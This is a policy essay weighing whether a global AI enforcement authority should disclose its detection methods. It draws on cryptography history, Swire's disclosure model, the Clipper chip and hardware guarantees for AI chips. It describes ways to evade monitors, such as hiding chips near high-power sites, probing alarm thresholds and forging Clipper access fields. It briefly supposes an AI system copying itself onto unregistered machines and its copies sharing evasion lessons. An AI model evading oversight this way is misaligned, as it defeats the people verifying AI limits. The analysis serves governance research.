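# Should a Global AI Enforcement Authority Publish How It Detects Violations?

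## What the authority would have to detect, and what it could publish

A global AI enforcement authority would have worldwide power to detect and stop violations of agreed limits on artificial intelligence. No such body exists, but governments, AI companies and researchers have begun to discuss limits that would need one, or something like it. The rules would be public, as laws are, but the authority would have to decide early whether, and in how much detail, to publish how it detects violations.

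Suppose the rules require owners to register every advanced AI chip, and the authority finds unregistered chips by comparing a building's electricity use with the business its owner claims to run there. Inspectors would visit a warehouse that uses as much power as a small town. If the authority publishes this method, engineers everywhere can look for mistakes in it, and a wrongly accused company can show where the comparison failed. But someone trying to hide chips can read the same document and put them next to an aluminium smelter, where high electricity use is expected. If the authority keeps the method secret, that person may well choose the warehouse, but outsiders can't tell whether the method works or whether the authority raids warehouses for other reasons.

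### What it would look for

The authority would enforce only a short list of prohibitions worldwide, such as a ban on training models above an agreed size, and would leave crime, taxes and the ordinary use of computers to national governments. A party trying to evade detection might be a state, a company, a single person or an AI system, for instance one that copies itself onto unregistered machines. Most of the parties that have to put up with inspections of their chips and data centres would presumably be honest.

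*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the closest thing to a blueprint. It proposes a coalition of states with a technical body to coordinate restrictions and verification. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and monitor their use. It would prohibit any concentration of computing power greater than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each draws at most about 700 watts, so sixteen draw at most about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower. The electricity comparison that revealed the warehouse would never reveal a violation this small.

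This is one reason to track the chips instead of searching for data centres, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends putting most of the effort there. Few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to watch, while secret data centres may be hard to spot and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and leave cameras behind. Or each chip could report its location, with distant servers timing its replies to check how far away it is. Once the authority knows where the chips are, it has to establish that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier confirms as much of the register as it can, then works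 out whether the hours left unexplained would be enough for a violation.

They assume that the evader is a well-funded state, and they judged in 2024 that most of the mechanisms still needed years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges. An authority can prove that hidden chips exist by finding some, but no instrument will let it fully prove that there are none.

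### How near the world is to having one

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, is the closest that governments have come so far to creating a global AI enforcement authority. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission signed it on 21 September 2026. It asks the members of the United Nations to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed," but gives that institution no power to stop anyone. Neither the United States nor China signed it. A day later Donald Trump spoke at the UN General Assembly, and AFP summed up his position in the headline *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Some of the companies that an authority would inspect are more supportive. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI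 had joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog.

Washington and Beijing prefer to deal with each other directly. During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described a further understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved. It is hard to see how an inspector could check this. *Verification for International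 AI Governance* also predicts severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of weapons.

Researchers from both countries have gone further than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad aims into claims that one side can check about the other, through oversight, technical proof or the computing infrastructure. They add that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others and that workable arrangements need more research and testing.

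On 9 November, six states and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their model evaluations and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools and protocols for attacking a model to find its faults. Model evaluations are also a detection method, so the signatories have in effect promised to publish some of their methods, though how much they publish depends on what they count as sensitive.

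### Kerckhoffs's rule

The argument for openness goes back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. Armies had protected their messages with codebooks, which listed secret meanings for words. The telegraph increased the number of messages, and so more people in the field needed a codebook. If an army lost one on the battlefield, the whole system was compromised, and the army had to compile a new codebook and get a copy to everyone.

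The second of Kerckhoffs's six requirements for a field cipher, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The third requirement makes this possible. Correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like, so if a soldier loses the cipher device, the army only has to change the key.

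The American mathematician Claude Shannon put the same idea more bluntly in 1949: "the enemy knows the system." Designers should assume that the enemy will learn everything about a system almost at once. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalled a former official of the US National Security Agency telling him that the agency planned as if the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

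Neither Kerckhoffs nor Shannon said that ciphers should be published, though. A government can follow their rule and still keep the design secret, as governments often do with the ciphers that protect classified information. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, later went further and recommended disclosure, making "open design" one of its principles. They wrote that a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords and never on attackers not knowing the design, which engineers now call security through obscurity. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely used system secret. An AI authority therefore has to decide whether to build methods that would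 still work if an evader had the full description, and then, separately, whether to publish that description.

### Keys and commitments

A key in this sense is a short, random secret. Its owner can replace it at once, and anyone can calculate how hard it is to guess. A key of *n* binary digits has 2ⁿ possible values, and someone who tries them one by one needs about half that many attempts on average. For 128 digits, a machine that makes a trillion guesses a second would take around five billion billion years. Nobody can do this calculation for most secrets, such as the fact that the authority reads electricity bills, which an evader could perhaps guess in an afternoon.

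A commitment is a way to fix a record now and show it later. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing even one comma gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. Suppose a data centre adds a random number to Monday's activity log, gives the authority the fingerprint of the result, and keeps the log itself. The random number prevents anyone from recovering the log by fingerprinting guesses. On Friday the authority asks for the log and the random number, computes the fingerprint, and compares it with the one it already has.

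*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* bases an inspection scheme on this. Taps on the data centre's network capture a record of the traffic, and the system commits to that record before anyone randomly chooses which pieces to examine. The operator therefore cannot alter the record after learning that someone will look at it. But a commitment doesn't prove that the record was true to begin with, so it matters a good deal who or what wrote it.

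### The parts of a detection method

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, from methods that need no access to the suspected country to methods that need special rules for hardware, and gives possible evasion techniques for each. Since the general ideas are already public, an authority could keep only the details secret, and it can decide separately whether to publish each one.

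| Part of the method | In the search for hidden chips | What an evader gains by learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument design | Electricity meters, satellite cameras, the circuit with which a chip reports its location | Knowledge of which physical traces to reduce |
| Analysis software | The program that compares a site's power use with its declared business | A copy to rehearse against |
| Alarm settings | The unexplained load that sends inspectors out | The amount of cheating that brings no visit |
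| Procedure for choosing targets | A rule such as "every large site yearly, and one in ten of the rest at random" | A sense of which sites seldom get a visit |
| The draw | The sites that chance has picked for this week | Time to move the chips |
| Keys | The secret with which a chip signs its location report | The power to forge reports |
| Human and intelligence sources | A technician who talked, an intercepted invoice | A person to silence or a leak to close |

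The parts differ in how long a leak does damage. A stolen draw is worthless once the inspections are over, and the authority can easily make another. Keys are nearly as easy to replace, though a key burned into a chip at the factory is harder to change than one a telegraph officer memorised. Scher and Thiergart regard the theft of such a key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, since a thief could make a chip appear to be anywhere. The authority can change an alarm setting, but an evader can find the new one by gradually increasing the monitored activity until inspectors respond. Exposing a human source does the most lasting damage, because the authority can't replace a technician the way it replaces a key. Kerckhoffs's rule fits the draw and the keys well but hardly fits the sources, and most of the disagreement is about the parts in between.

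### A barrier and a detector

There is reason for caution in applying the rule even to those parts, because Kerckhoffs was writing about a barrier. An enemy who intercepts a telegram and knows exactly how the cipher works must still guess the key to read it. A detector registers a trace but blocks nobody, so an evader tries to leave a different trace, or to leave it where nobody is looking. The company beside the smelter, for example, has evaded the electricity comparison without breaking it in any sense a cryptographer would recognise. Changing what a detector registers while continuing the forbidden conduct is usually called gaming, and it is easier with a description of the detector.

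The useful test for any detection method is whether it detects a violation about as often when the evader has read its full description as when the evader has not. Passing this test doesn't prove that a method is good, since a method that never detects a violation also passes.

A detector can be made to work more like a barrier. If the authority knows of every chip from the factory onwards, and each chip must keep proving where it is, then a missing report alerts the authority. An evader can no longer escape detection just by going somewhere else. It has to either forge a signature, which again means defeating a cryptographic key, or obtain chips that the authority never knew about. Scher and Thiergart give other reasons for tracking chips, but this may be the best one for an authority that wants to publish its methods.

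People who face this choice in other fields have reached three different answers. Many security engineers would publish everything except the keys, arguing that a method that fails once an evader has read about it was too weak to rely on. Police forces, tax offices and intelligence services keep their detection methods secret because the people they are looking for adapt. The legal scholar Peter Swire has modelled when such secrecy helps. Some inspectors take a middle course. They publish the method, including how they choose targets, and keep only the result of the random draw secret until they arrive.

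Hardly anyone has argued for these positions with a global AI authority in mind, so the case for each has to come from writing about ciphers, surveillance, arms inspections or the verification of AI agreements. Some of the people who hold these positions might take a different view on AI chips.

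## The case for publishing everything except the keys

Engineers who want to publish detection methods still keep some secrets, but they choose them carefully. The computer scientist Edward Felten gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than algorithms, the procedures by which a system works, in *Security by Obscurity*, a response to Peter Swire's model on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. First, people can easily use different keys in different places and at different times, so losing one does only local damage, whereas it is hard to keep varying an algorithm. Second, anyone can calculate how much work it takes to guess a random key, but there is no such calculation for guessing an algorithm.

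Both reasons carry over to detectors. Suppose that every AI chip signs its location reports with its own key. If a thief extracts one chip's key, the authority cancels that key and replaces the chip, and the rest go on reporting. But if the authority relies on a secret way of finding hidden chips in electricity records, one disgruntled analyst could compromise the method everywhere by leaking it, and the authority might need years to invent another. It might not even notice the leak, because evaders who knew the method would stop turning up in the results. The authority can guard against unnoticed key theft by changing keys every few months, but it can't replace a detection method that often.

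The second reason matters when the authority has to tell governments how reliable it is, because it can state the odds of someone forging a signature but not of someone guessing a secret method.

Felten accepts that some things can't be protected with a key. An army sending a troopship across an ocean can't encrypt the ship, so it keeps the route secret. He thinks armies break Kerckhoffs's rule mainly because they have no alternative. The authority has the same problem with its human sources, but not with chips that report their location, because it can publish everything about those chips except the keys.

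### How security engineers came to prefer openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI researchers can learn from the security community's long argument about secrecy. They concede that hiding a design can help. An attacker who doesn't know how a system works has to find out first, so a very good system may be slightly safer if its makers say nothing about it. But they argue that people who rely on secrecy feel safer than they are, and that their systems tend to get weaker because fewer outsiders look for faults. A malicious person can still find those faults, even if nobody has published them.

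The security community learned this slowly. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers shared news of faults by email, and companies were more likely than they are now to respond with legal threats. But in 1991 the encryption company RSA offered prizes for finding weaknesses in its systems, and many companies now pay for reports of faults. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses new ciphers through competitions that require a full public description of every candidate. Companies use the winners even in products whose overall design they keep secret.

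Hall and colleagues also describe how organisations used to publish "anonymised" personal records. Experts questioned this practice for years, with little effect. Organisations became more careful after researchers identified individuals in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. An authority that publishes its detectors can hope for similar demonstrations, because they are harder to ignore than doubts.

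Openness in this tradition allows for delay. A researcher who finds a fault usually tells the maker first and publishes later, to give the maker time to fix it. The authority could do the same, though the delay might be long if the fault is in the hardware of chips already in use.

Much of this experience is folklore, as Hall and colleagues admit, and written records are sparse and scattered. The evidence is expert testimony rather than a measured comparison of open and secret systems. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly.

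The most important limit that Hall and colleagues admit, for a detector, concerns metrics, the measurements on which a system bases its decisions. People game a measurement once they know it has consequences, and publishing it can make this easier. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in security research. They still see benefits in publishing metrics, because outsiders can't properly analyse a system without them. But an alarm setting is a metric in this sense, so the security community's experience supports publishing the circuit that signs a location report much more strongly than publishing the electricity load that triggers an inspection.

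### The Clipper chip

In the 1990s the US government built a monitoring device on the opposite principle. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone attachment that encrypted calls so well that even the police could not feasibly listen in. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs at the time, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly planned an alternative and the government persuaded AT&T to switch to it. The new device used the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a strong NSA cipher named Skipjack. At the start of each call, it also sent the chip at the other end an encrypted copy of the call's key, which investigators tapping the line could intercept and decrypt.

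This copy travelled in a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". The first 32 bits gave the chip's serial number. The next 80 held the key for the call, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. The last 16 were a checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was genuine. The sending chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's unique key. An investigator with legal authority would intercept the call, read the serial number, obtain the two halves and decrypt the conversation. To stop people from leaving the field out, the designers made the receiving chip decrypt nothing until it had a field with a valid checksum.

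The government classified the Skipjack cipher, the family key and how chips created the field and its checksum. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) referred to the cipher and the field without specifying either, and tamper-resistant hardware was supposed to stop anyone from reading them out of the chip.

The government kept the SKIPJACK cipher secret to protect its own ability to monitor calls, not to protect callers. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) explained in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that the cipher would be just as strong if everyone knew how it worked. But people who knew it could build devices that lacked a working access field and could still communicate with Clipper telephones. An AI authority might also want to keep its methods secret to protect its ability to monitor.

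The government invited Brickell and four other outside experts to examine the classified cipher. One of them was also working on AT&T's Clipper telephone. They met for three days in June 1993 and three in July, and ran tests in between. They had no time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They found no significant risk that anyone would break it. NSA staff also briefed them on the access field, but parts of the wider system were unfinished, so they left their verdict on that system for a later report.

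Blaze studied the system as an outsider. After he and his colleague Steven Bellovin posted a neutral summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters. He left with sample cards containing a relative of the Clipper chip and permission to publish whatever he found. Most of the technical questions people were asking about the system required classified information to answer. So he chose to investigate what stops someone from using the cipher without a valid access field, which he could test by sending data to a card and watching the result.

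Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, reported that the card rejected a field if he changed any single digit, and that it rejected fields left over from earlier sessions. But a receiving chip doesn't have the sender's unique key or serial number, so it can only verify the checksum. A checksum of 16 binary digits has 65,536 possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 will pass. At 38 milliseconds per string, Blaze's equipment needed about 42 minutes on average to find a fake that worked, and sixty cards together would need less than 45 seconds. Someone who sent such a fake could exchange messages with an ordinary user under the strong cipher, while an investigator who unlocked the field would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key.

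A 42-minute wait is too long for a telephone call but acceptable for email or stored files, and Blaze built a file-storage program that used the trick. Evading wiretaps was even easier if both people wanted to, because the sender could leave out the field and the receiver's card could generate its own and feed it back to itself.

This is a good example of Felten's second reason. At the speed Blaze measured, one card would need about five years to fake a checksum of 32 binary digits and about 22 billion years to fake one of 64. Anyone who knew the checksum's length could do this calculation. The field had no spare room, so a longer checksum would have meant redesigning much of the system or leaving out part of the call's key. Blaze notes that Ken Shirriff pointed out on an internet forum on 27 January 1994 that the checksum might be vulnerable. That was thirteen days before NIST published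 the standard.

NIST (1994) stressed that Blaze had used an "openly disclosed fact", the length of the checksum. Hiding the length too would not have helped for long, because the government intended to let people buy the cards off the shelf, and anyone with a card could work out the length by counting how many random strings they had to try before one passed.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* also said that government researchers already knew a determined user could defeat the access field. The government thought such a user would choose something simpler, such as another encryption device. If the designers did already know about the flaw, Blaze's finding was new only to everyone else who was supposed to rely on the system. According to Blaze, the NSA then planned to make the attack harder in later versions.

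Clipper's commercial failure is weak evidence about secrecy. Blaze thinks it would have failed even with a sound access field, because it required expensive hardware when software could do the same job, and because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. Its cipher, Skipjack, held up fairly well after the government declassified it on 24 June 1998. *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) describes an attack on a version with 16 of the 32 rounds, which took only a few hours to find, but the paper does not break the full cipher. The secret review's verdict on the cipher was therefore reasonable, but the reviewers had postponed judgement on the part that enforced monitoring, which is where the weakness was.

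### Devices that rival states can examine

Americans who distrusted Clipper could refuse to buy it, but under a global AI agreement a state would have to accept monitoring devices inside its most important data centres, and its rivals might have helped to design them. The state would worry that the devices could spy on its models or shut down its chips, while its rivals would worry that it had arranged a secret way to cheat. Neither side would want to depend on a device it couldn't examine, even if the other side vouched for it.

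One solution is an inspector whom everybody trusts, who looks at everything and reports only whether the host has kept to the rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find an organisation that all major powers would trust in this role. They propose using hardware instead, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, and all data and instructions to and from the chip pass through it. The processor could, for example, sign a statement that the owner had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would cause the signing key to be erased, and the makers could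 also design the chip to destroy itself.

The designers would publish everything about the device except the keys. But a published design doesn't prove that the installed chips match it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) therefore suggest comparing the design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) imagine that testers would extensively test about one in a thousand finished devices, try to set off their tamper responses, and image at least some of them in great detail.

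If testers sample a fraction *p* of all devices and a saboteur has altered *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one in a thousand sampled, the chance is 0.1 per cent for one altered device, 63 per cent for 1,000 and more than 99 per cent for 5,000. The check is therefore much better at catching preparations for a large secret training run, which takes many chips, than an attempt to smuggle out one model, which might take only one chip.

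The testers also have to recognise sabotage. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon without changing its layout, so an ordinary optical inspection would miss it. And a chip that matches its design exactly could still have a weakness planted in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA planted weaknesses in two public American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. To guard against hidden weaknesses, they suggest that rival states design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If the states can't work together on this, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor. The device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed, so each bloc would need to trust only its own.

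The enclosure is a harder problem than the processor. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification, but no such proof covers every drill, chemical or laser that someone might use on an enclosure. Aarne and Petrie call the design of physical defences a much less established science than cryptography, and think states may need to develop new defences together. They also suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc.

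An open project can learn little from industry practice here. When Petrie and Aarne looked at the enclosures with the highest US security rating, from IBM and Private Machines, they found little public information about how these resist tampering. They think this is probably because hardware security commonly relies on obscurity, since attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography. So advocates of publishing everything except the keys don't yet have an enclosure that they know would withstand a hostile state with the full drawings. They may have to settle at first for seals and cameras that reveal tampering afterwards. These would probably expose anyone who tampered with a large share of the chips in a data centre, even if a few seals failed.

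### Rehearsal

The most serious objection to publication is that it lets an evader rehearse. With the full design, an evader can build a replica, test attacks on it in private, and approach the real detector only after finding one that works. Blaze did something similar when he used his card to find fakes that another chip would accept. He also pointed out that writing the software for such an attack takes some expertise but installing it takes almost none, so many evaders could use an attack that one of them had perfected.

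Supporters of open design reply that the authority must assume a capable state already knows the design. Such a state will have thousands of the devices in its data centres, as well as laboratories that can take them apart, and it can bribe an engineer who worked on them. Outsiders with far fewer resources extracted the secret ciphers of TETRA, a radio system that many police forces use. If the adversary is a state, secrecy may therefore hide the design mainly from people who would have reported its faults.

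This reply is weaker when the evader is a company or a single person, because publication would give them details that a state could work out for itself. How much that matters depends on where the agreement sets its limits. Only states and very large companies can afford the biggest training runs, and they can probably afford to take a chip apart as well. But if the limit is as low as sixteen H100s, many people who could never afford a laboratory for taking chips apart could still afford to exceed it.

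## The case for keeping detection methods secret

Firewalls, popular programs and ciphers have to hold against attackers who know how they work, because so many people attack them so often. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) considers how far this reasoning extends to other defences. It concludes that whether hiding a defence helps or hurts depends on the conditions, and that the conditions usually favour hiding surveillance. Swire's model is a good account of why police forces and tax offices might be right to keep their methods secret.

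### The pit and the camera

Swire's example of a hidden defence is a leaf-covered pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser may well fall in, but the second probably won't, because the first may have radioed a friend or posted the pit's location on the internet. The owner can respond by filling in old pits and digging new ones in random places every few days, so that knowing where the old ones were doesn't help trespassers.

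Secrecy works best when an attack is the first of its kind, when attackers learn little from it, and when they can't share what they learn. Swire sums up these conditions as how closely each new attack resembles a first attack. Keys also fit the model, because a thief who has stolen one must start again to get the next.

Packaged software is the opposite case, because a hacker can attack it repeatedly. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, where the designer has rigged eleven to freeze the program permanently. A hacker with only one copy would be foolish to try, but one with many copies can keep trying until something works and then tell everyone else.

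Openness can also improve a defence over time, because outsiders find faults and the owner fixes them. Swire expects this to matter most when a system has many faults, when attackers will probe it anyway, when other people have to connect their own systems to it, and when much of the expertise is outside the organisation. But if the owner cannot fix a weakness, publication reveals it to attackers without improving the defence. The electricity comparison has such a weakness, because a few racks of chips beside an aluminium smelter will still be hard to see however many engineers study the problem.

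Swire then replaces the pit with a hidden camera. Unlike the pit, the camera stays hidden however often a trespasser walks past, unless the owner publishes a picture from it and someone works out from the angle where it must be. Swire concludes that the growth of computer networks made secrecy a poor defence for firewalls but gives no similar reason to publish how wiretaps and intrusion detectors work. An AI authority's satellites, electricity analysis and network taps are more like the camera than the pit, so the engineers' success with open ciphers doesn't show that the authority should publish its methods.

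The model depends heavily on how much attackers learn, which is hard to know. In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security engineer Adam Shostack argued that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a reply below the post that this was often hard, and added that surveillance had seemed to him the one clear case, because it depends entirely on keeping sources and methods secret.

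### Four cases

Swire developed the model further in a 2004 article. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it, he distinguishes four cases by how much disclosure would help attackers, by showing them a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders, by teaching them to fix the weakness or warning more of them about it.

| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
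|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Open source | Information sharing |
| Disclosure helps defenders little | Public domain | Military and intelligence |

Open-source programmers assume that attackers gain little from reading the code, that reviewers will improve it, and that the improvements will reach everyone who uses it. Generals assume that publishing a minefield map helps only the enemy. Information sharing, as between the FBI and the CIA, is harder because a warning is useful to attackers and defenders alike, so the defender has to get it to friends without letting anyone else see it. Disclosing information that is already public makes little difference.

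An AI authority would have information about its detection methods in each box. The circuit that signs a chip's location report belongs with open source, while the electricity load that triggers an inspection belongs with the minefield map. If an inspector discovered a new way to open a chip's enclosure without leaving a mark, the authority would want to warn every other inspector and nobody else. Everyone knows that satellites can photograph large buildings, so it matters little whether the authority admits to using them.

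Swire concludes that secrecy suits an army because an army can identify its own soldiers and order them to adopt a better defence. Disclosure is more useful when the defenders are numerous and independent and nobody can reach them without also reaching the attackers. The authority is like an army in its dealings with its own inspectors, but not with data-centre operators. Operators have to install and maintain some of its equipment, and any of them might also be an evader, so the authority cannot warn only the honest ones.

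### Carnivore

Swire applied his distinction to a real detector, Carnivore, the FBI's system for intercepting email, which the bureau later renamed DCS1000. During hearings in the autumn of 2000, supporters of open-source software called on the FBI to publish Carnivore's code, and some repeated the slogan that there is no security through obscurity. They seem to have thought that outside programmers would improve the system.

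Swire doubted this. The people whose email Carnivore intercepted didn't learn how it worked from the experience, so each of them knew about as little as the first. The FBI also said that anyone with the code could evade the system. Swire thought people should be sceptical of such claims from agencies, because repeated studies had found that agencies classify far more than they need to, but he found this one plausible.

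He still thought there might be a good case for publishing the code, because people could then check whether the FBI was collecting more than it should. That accountability might be worth some loss of effectiveness. The argument is stronger where other checks are weaker. In ordinary criminal cases inside the United States, a federal judge generally saw the request first, and the target almost always learned of the tap once the investigation ended. But most uses of Carnivore up to then came under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and those targets never found out. Taps outside US territory generally needed no court order.

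A global authority would start out closer to the foreign taps than to the domestic ones, because no world court exists to approve its searches and an agreement might not create one. Others would therefore have a strong reason to object to the model that best supports the authority's secrecy. The authority could partly answer this objection by showing its software in confidence to judges or to experts from several countries, but this would do little to reassure a government that distrusted the experts.

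### A few patient states

Swire wrote about hackers, who are numerous and mostly impatient. The authority's most dangerous opponents would be a few states with plenty of money and years to plan, and some of Swire's conditions fit them better than others.

Governments trying to evade the authority would attack rarely, which favours secrecy. In 2001 the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, and no trap stays hidden through that many. A government that wants to train one forbidden model might make only one serious attempt in a decade. But it could prepare with many small experiments, each with an ordinary explanation. It could let a chip miss a location report and see how long the authority takes to ask about it, or run a registered data centre at odd hours and see whether anyone comes. Together, these experiments would make its one serious attempt more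 like a repeated attack.

What the state learns depends on the method and on what the authority does with the results. A satellite can photograph a secret site unnoticed, but when inspectors arrive, the site's owners know that something gave them away and will try to work out what. Swire discusses the same problem in the Second World War, when the Allies were reading German naval messages. If convoys turned away from every waiting submarine, the Germans might realise that their cipher had been broken, but if they didn't turn away, sailors would drown. In the First World War, British intelligence deciphered a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. To show the Americans the telegram without revealing that it could read German messages, it made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government.

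An authority that lied about its evidence in this way would struggle to keep the trust of the governments that support it. If it told the truth, each successful raid would reveal part of the method. It could also protect the method by not acting on some of what it knew, as the Allies sometimes had to consider, but then it would not stop the forbidden training runs it had detected.

States are also less likely than hackers to reveal what they learn. A hacker may publish a new trick to win admiration or a job, but a government that has evaded an international ban has strong reason to stay quiet, since an announcement would expose the violation and let the authority fix the weakness. Swire observes that attackers who profit from a trick often keep it secret. A weakness that one state discovers might therefore stay unknown to the others for a long time. A large state doesn't need help from other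 evaders, though, because its engineers, spies and companies can share lessons privately. If the evader is an AI system with many copies, the copies might also share lessons, and do so very quickly.

One reason for openness is that outsiders might offer useful help. The authority's devices would be new and complicated, and much of the expertise would be in chip companies and universities. Other people would also have to connect the devices to their own expensive machines, and they would want to know what was inside them. Swire gives the example of a law school that must share students' grades with its university. The school might reasonably ask to see the university's software if engineering undergraduates had written part of it.

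Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Swire notes that armies sometimes show their strength on purpose, because an enemy who can see the defences may decide not to attack. A detector can't deter a government that doesn't know it exists. The authority would presumably rather prevent a dangerous training run than discover one afterwards, so it has a reason to advertise that it can detect such runs, even if it keeps some of the details secret.

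Swire concedes the most to the engineers when the enemy is determined and competent, above all in wartime. He thinks a defender must then assume that the enemy knows about every flaw the defender knows about, and that obscurity gives no security. He contrasts such enemies with "script kiddies", people who follow somebody else's instructions for breaking into computers and often give up when a step fails. Secrecy is quite good at stopping them. If the authority's worst opponents are states, secrecy seems to protect it mainly from the evaders who matter least.

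His own history makes that conclusion less certain. Germany was a very determined enemy, and it kept using the cipher. The concession is about planning and, like Kerckhoffs's rule, doesn't require anyone to publish. The assumption may be too pessimistic, and in the meantime the enemy has to spend money and take risks to find out. This is an argument for the authority to design methods that would work even if they were known, but still not publish all of them.

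In *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Dave Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, argued to Swire on a mailing list that lessons from physical defenses such as pits and armies don't apply to computers. He asked whether Swire knew if someone had hacked him that day, and whether he knew if someone had stolen his chair. An AI authority faces both cases. A missing chip is like a missing chair, and an inspector who counts carefully will notice it whether or not the operator knows the counting procedure. A forbidden computation on a registered chip leaves the chip in place, so the authority has to infer the violation from records and measurements, and a description of the method is most useful to an evader in this second case.

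### What American law lets agencies withhold

The US Freedom of Information Act gives people a general right to government records, with exceptions. Exemption 7(E) covers techniques and procedures for law-enforcement investigations. It also covers guidelines for those investigations if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law." The US Department of Justice's guide *Exemption 7(E)* describes how judges interpreted these words through 2023.

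U.S. courts disagree about whether an agency must show any risk before it withholds a technique. Most either require it to or apply the test without discussing whether they have to. Two federal appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, have ruled that an agency must show a risk only when it withholds guidelines, and that techniques are exempt without one. Where the requirement does apply, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., calls it a "relatively low bar." The agency has to explain logically how the information might help someone get round the law, but it need not prove that anyone would.

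But an agency usually can't withhold a technique the public already knows about. Judges have refused to protect the secrecy of wiretaps, the use of post office boxes, phone calls under false pretences, and the planting of transponders on aircraft suspected of smuggling. An authority that hid trackers in chip shipments might get the same ruling once the practice was widely known.

Judges have accepted reasons to keep the details of a technique secret even when the technique itself is well known. In a case about bank surveillance, the judge accepted that some cameras may be visible as a deterrent while others sit at angles the public doesn't know, and that robbers could use information about the hidden ones. Another judge thought secrecy especially important for a method meant to work clandestinely rather than to prevent crime by being seen. Both distinctions fit Swire's analysis. Judges also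 accept that harmless facts can become revealing when combined, and on that ground one allowed the Secret Service to withhold the number of its staff on a trip. Another let the tax authorities conceal how much they had budgeted to investigate one person, because other people could learn from it when the money would run out.

If a global authority followed these rules, it could not withhold the fact that it looks at electricity use, because researchers have already published the idea. It could probably withhold the electrical load that triggers an inspection, because the Second Circuit counts the "triggers" for using a method as part of the technique. The authority might also be able to refuse to say whether it was watching a particular site, as courts have allowed the FBI to refuse to say whether a particular aircraft belongs to its surveillance programme.

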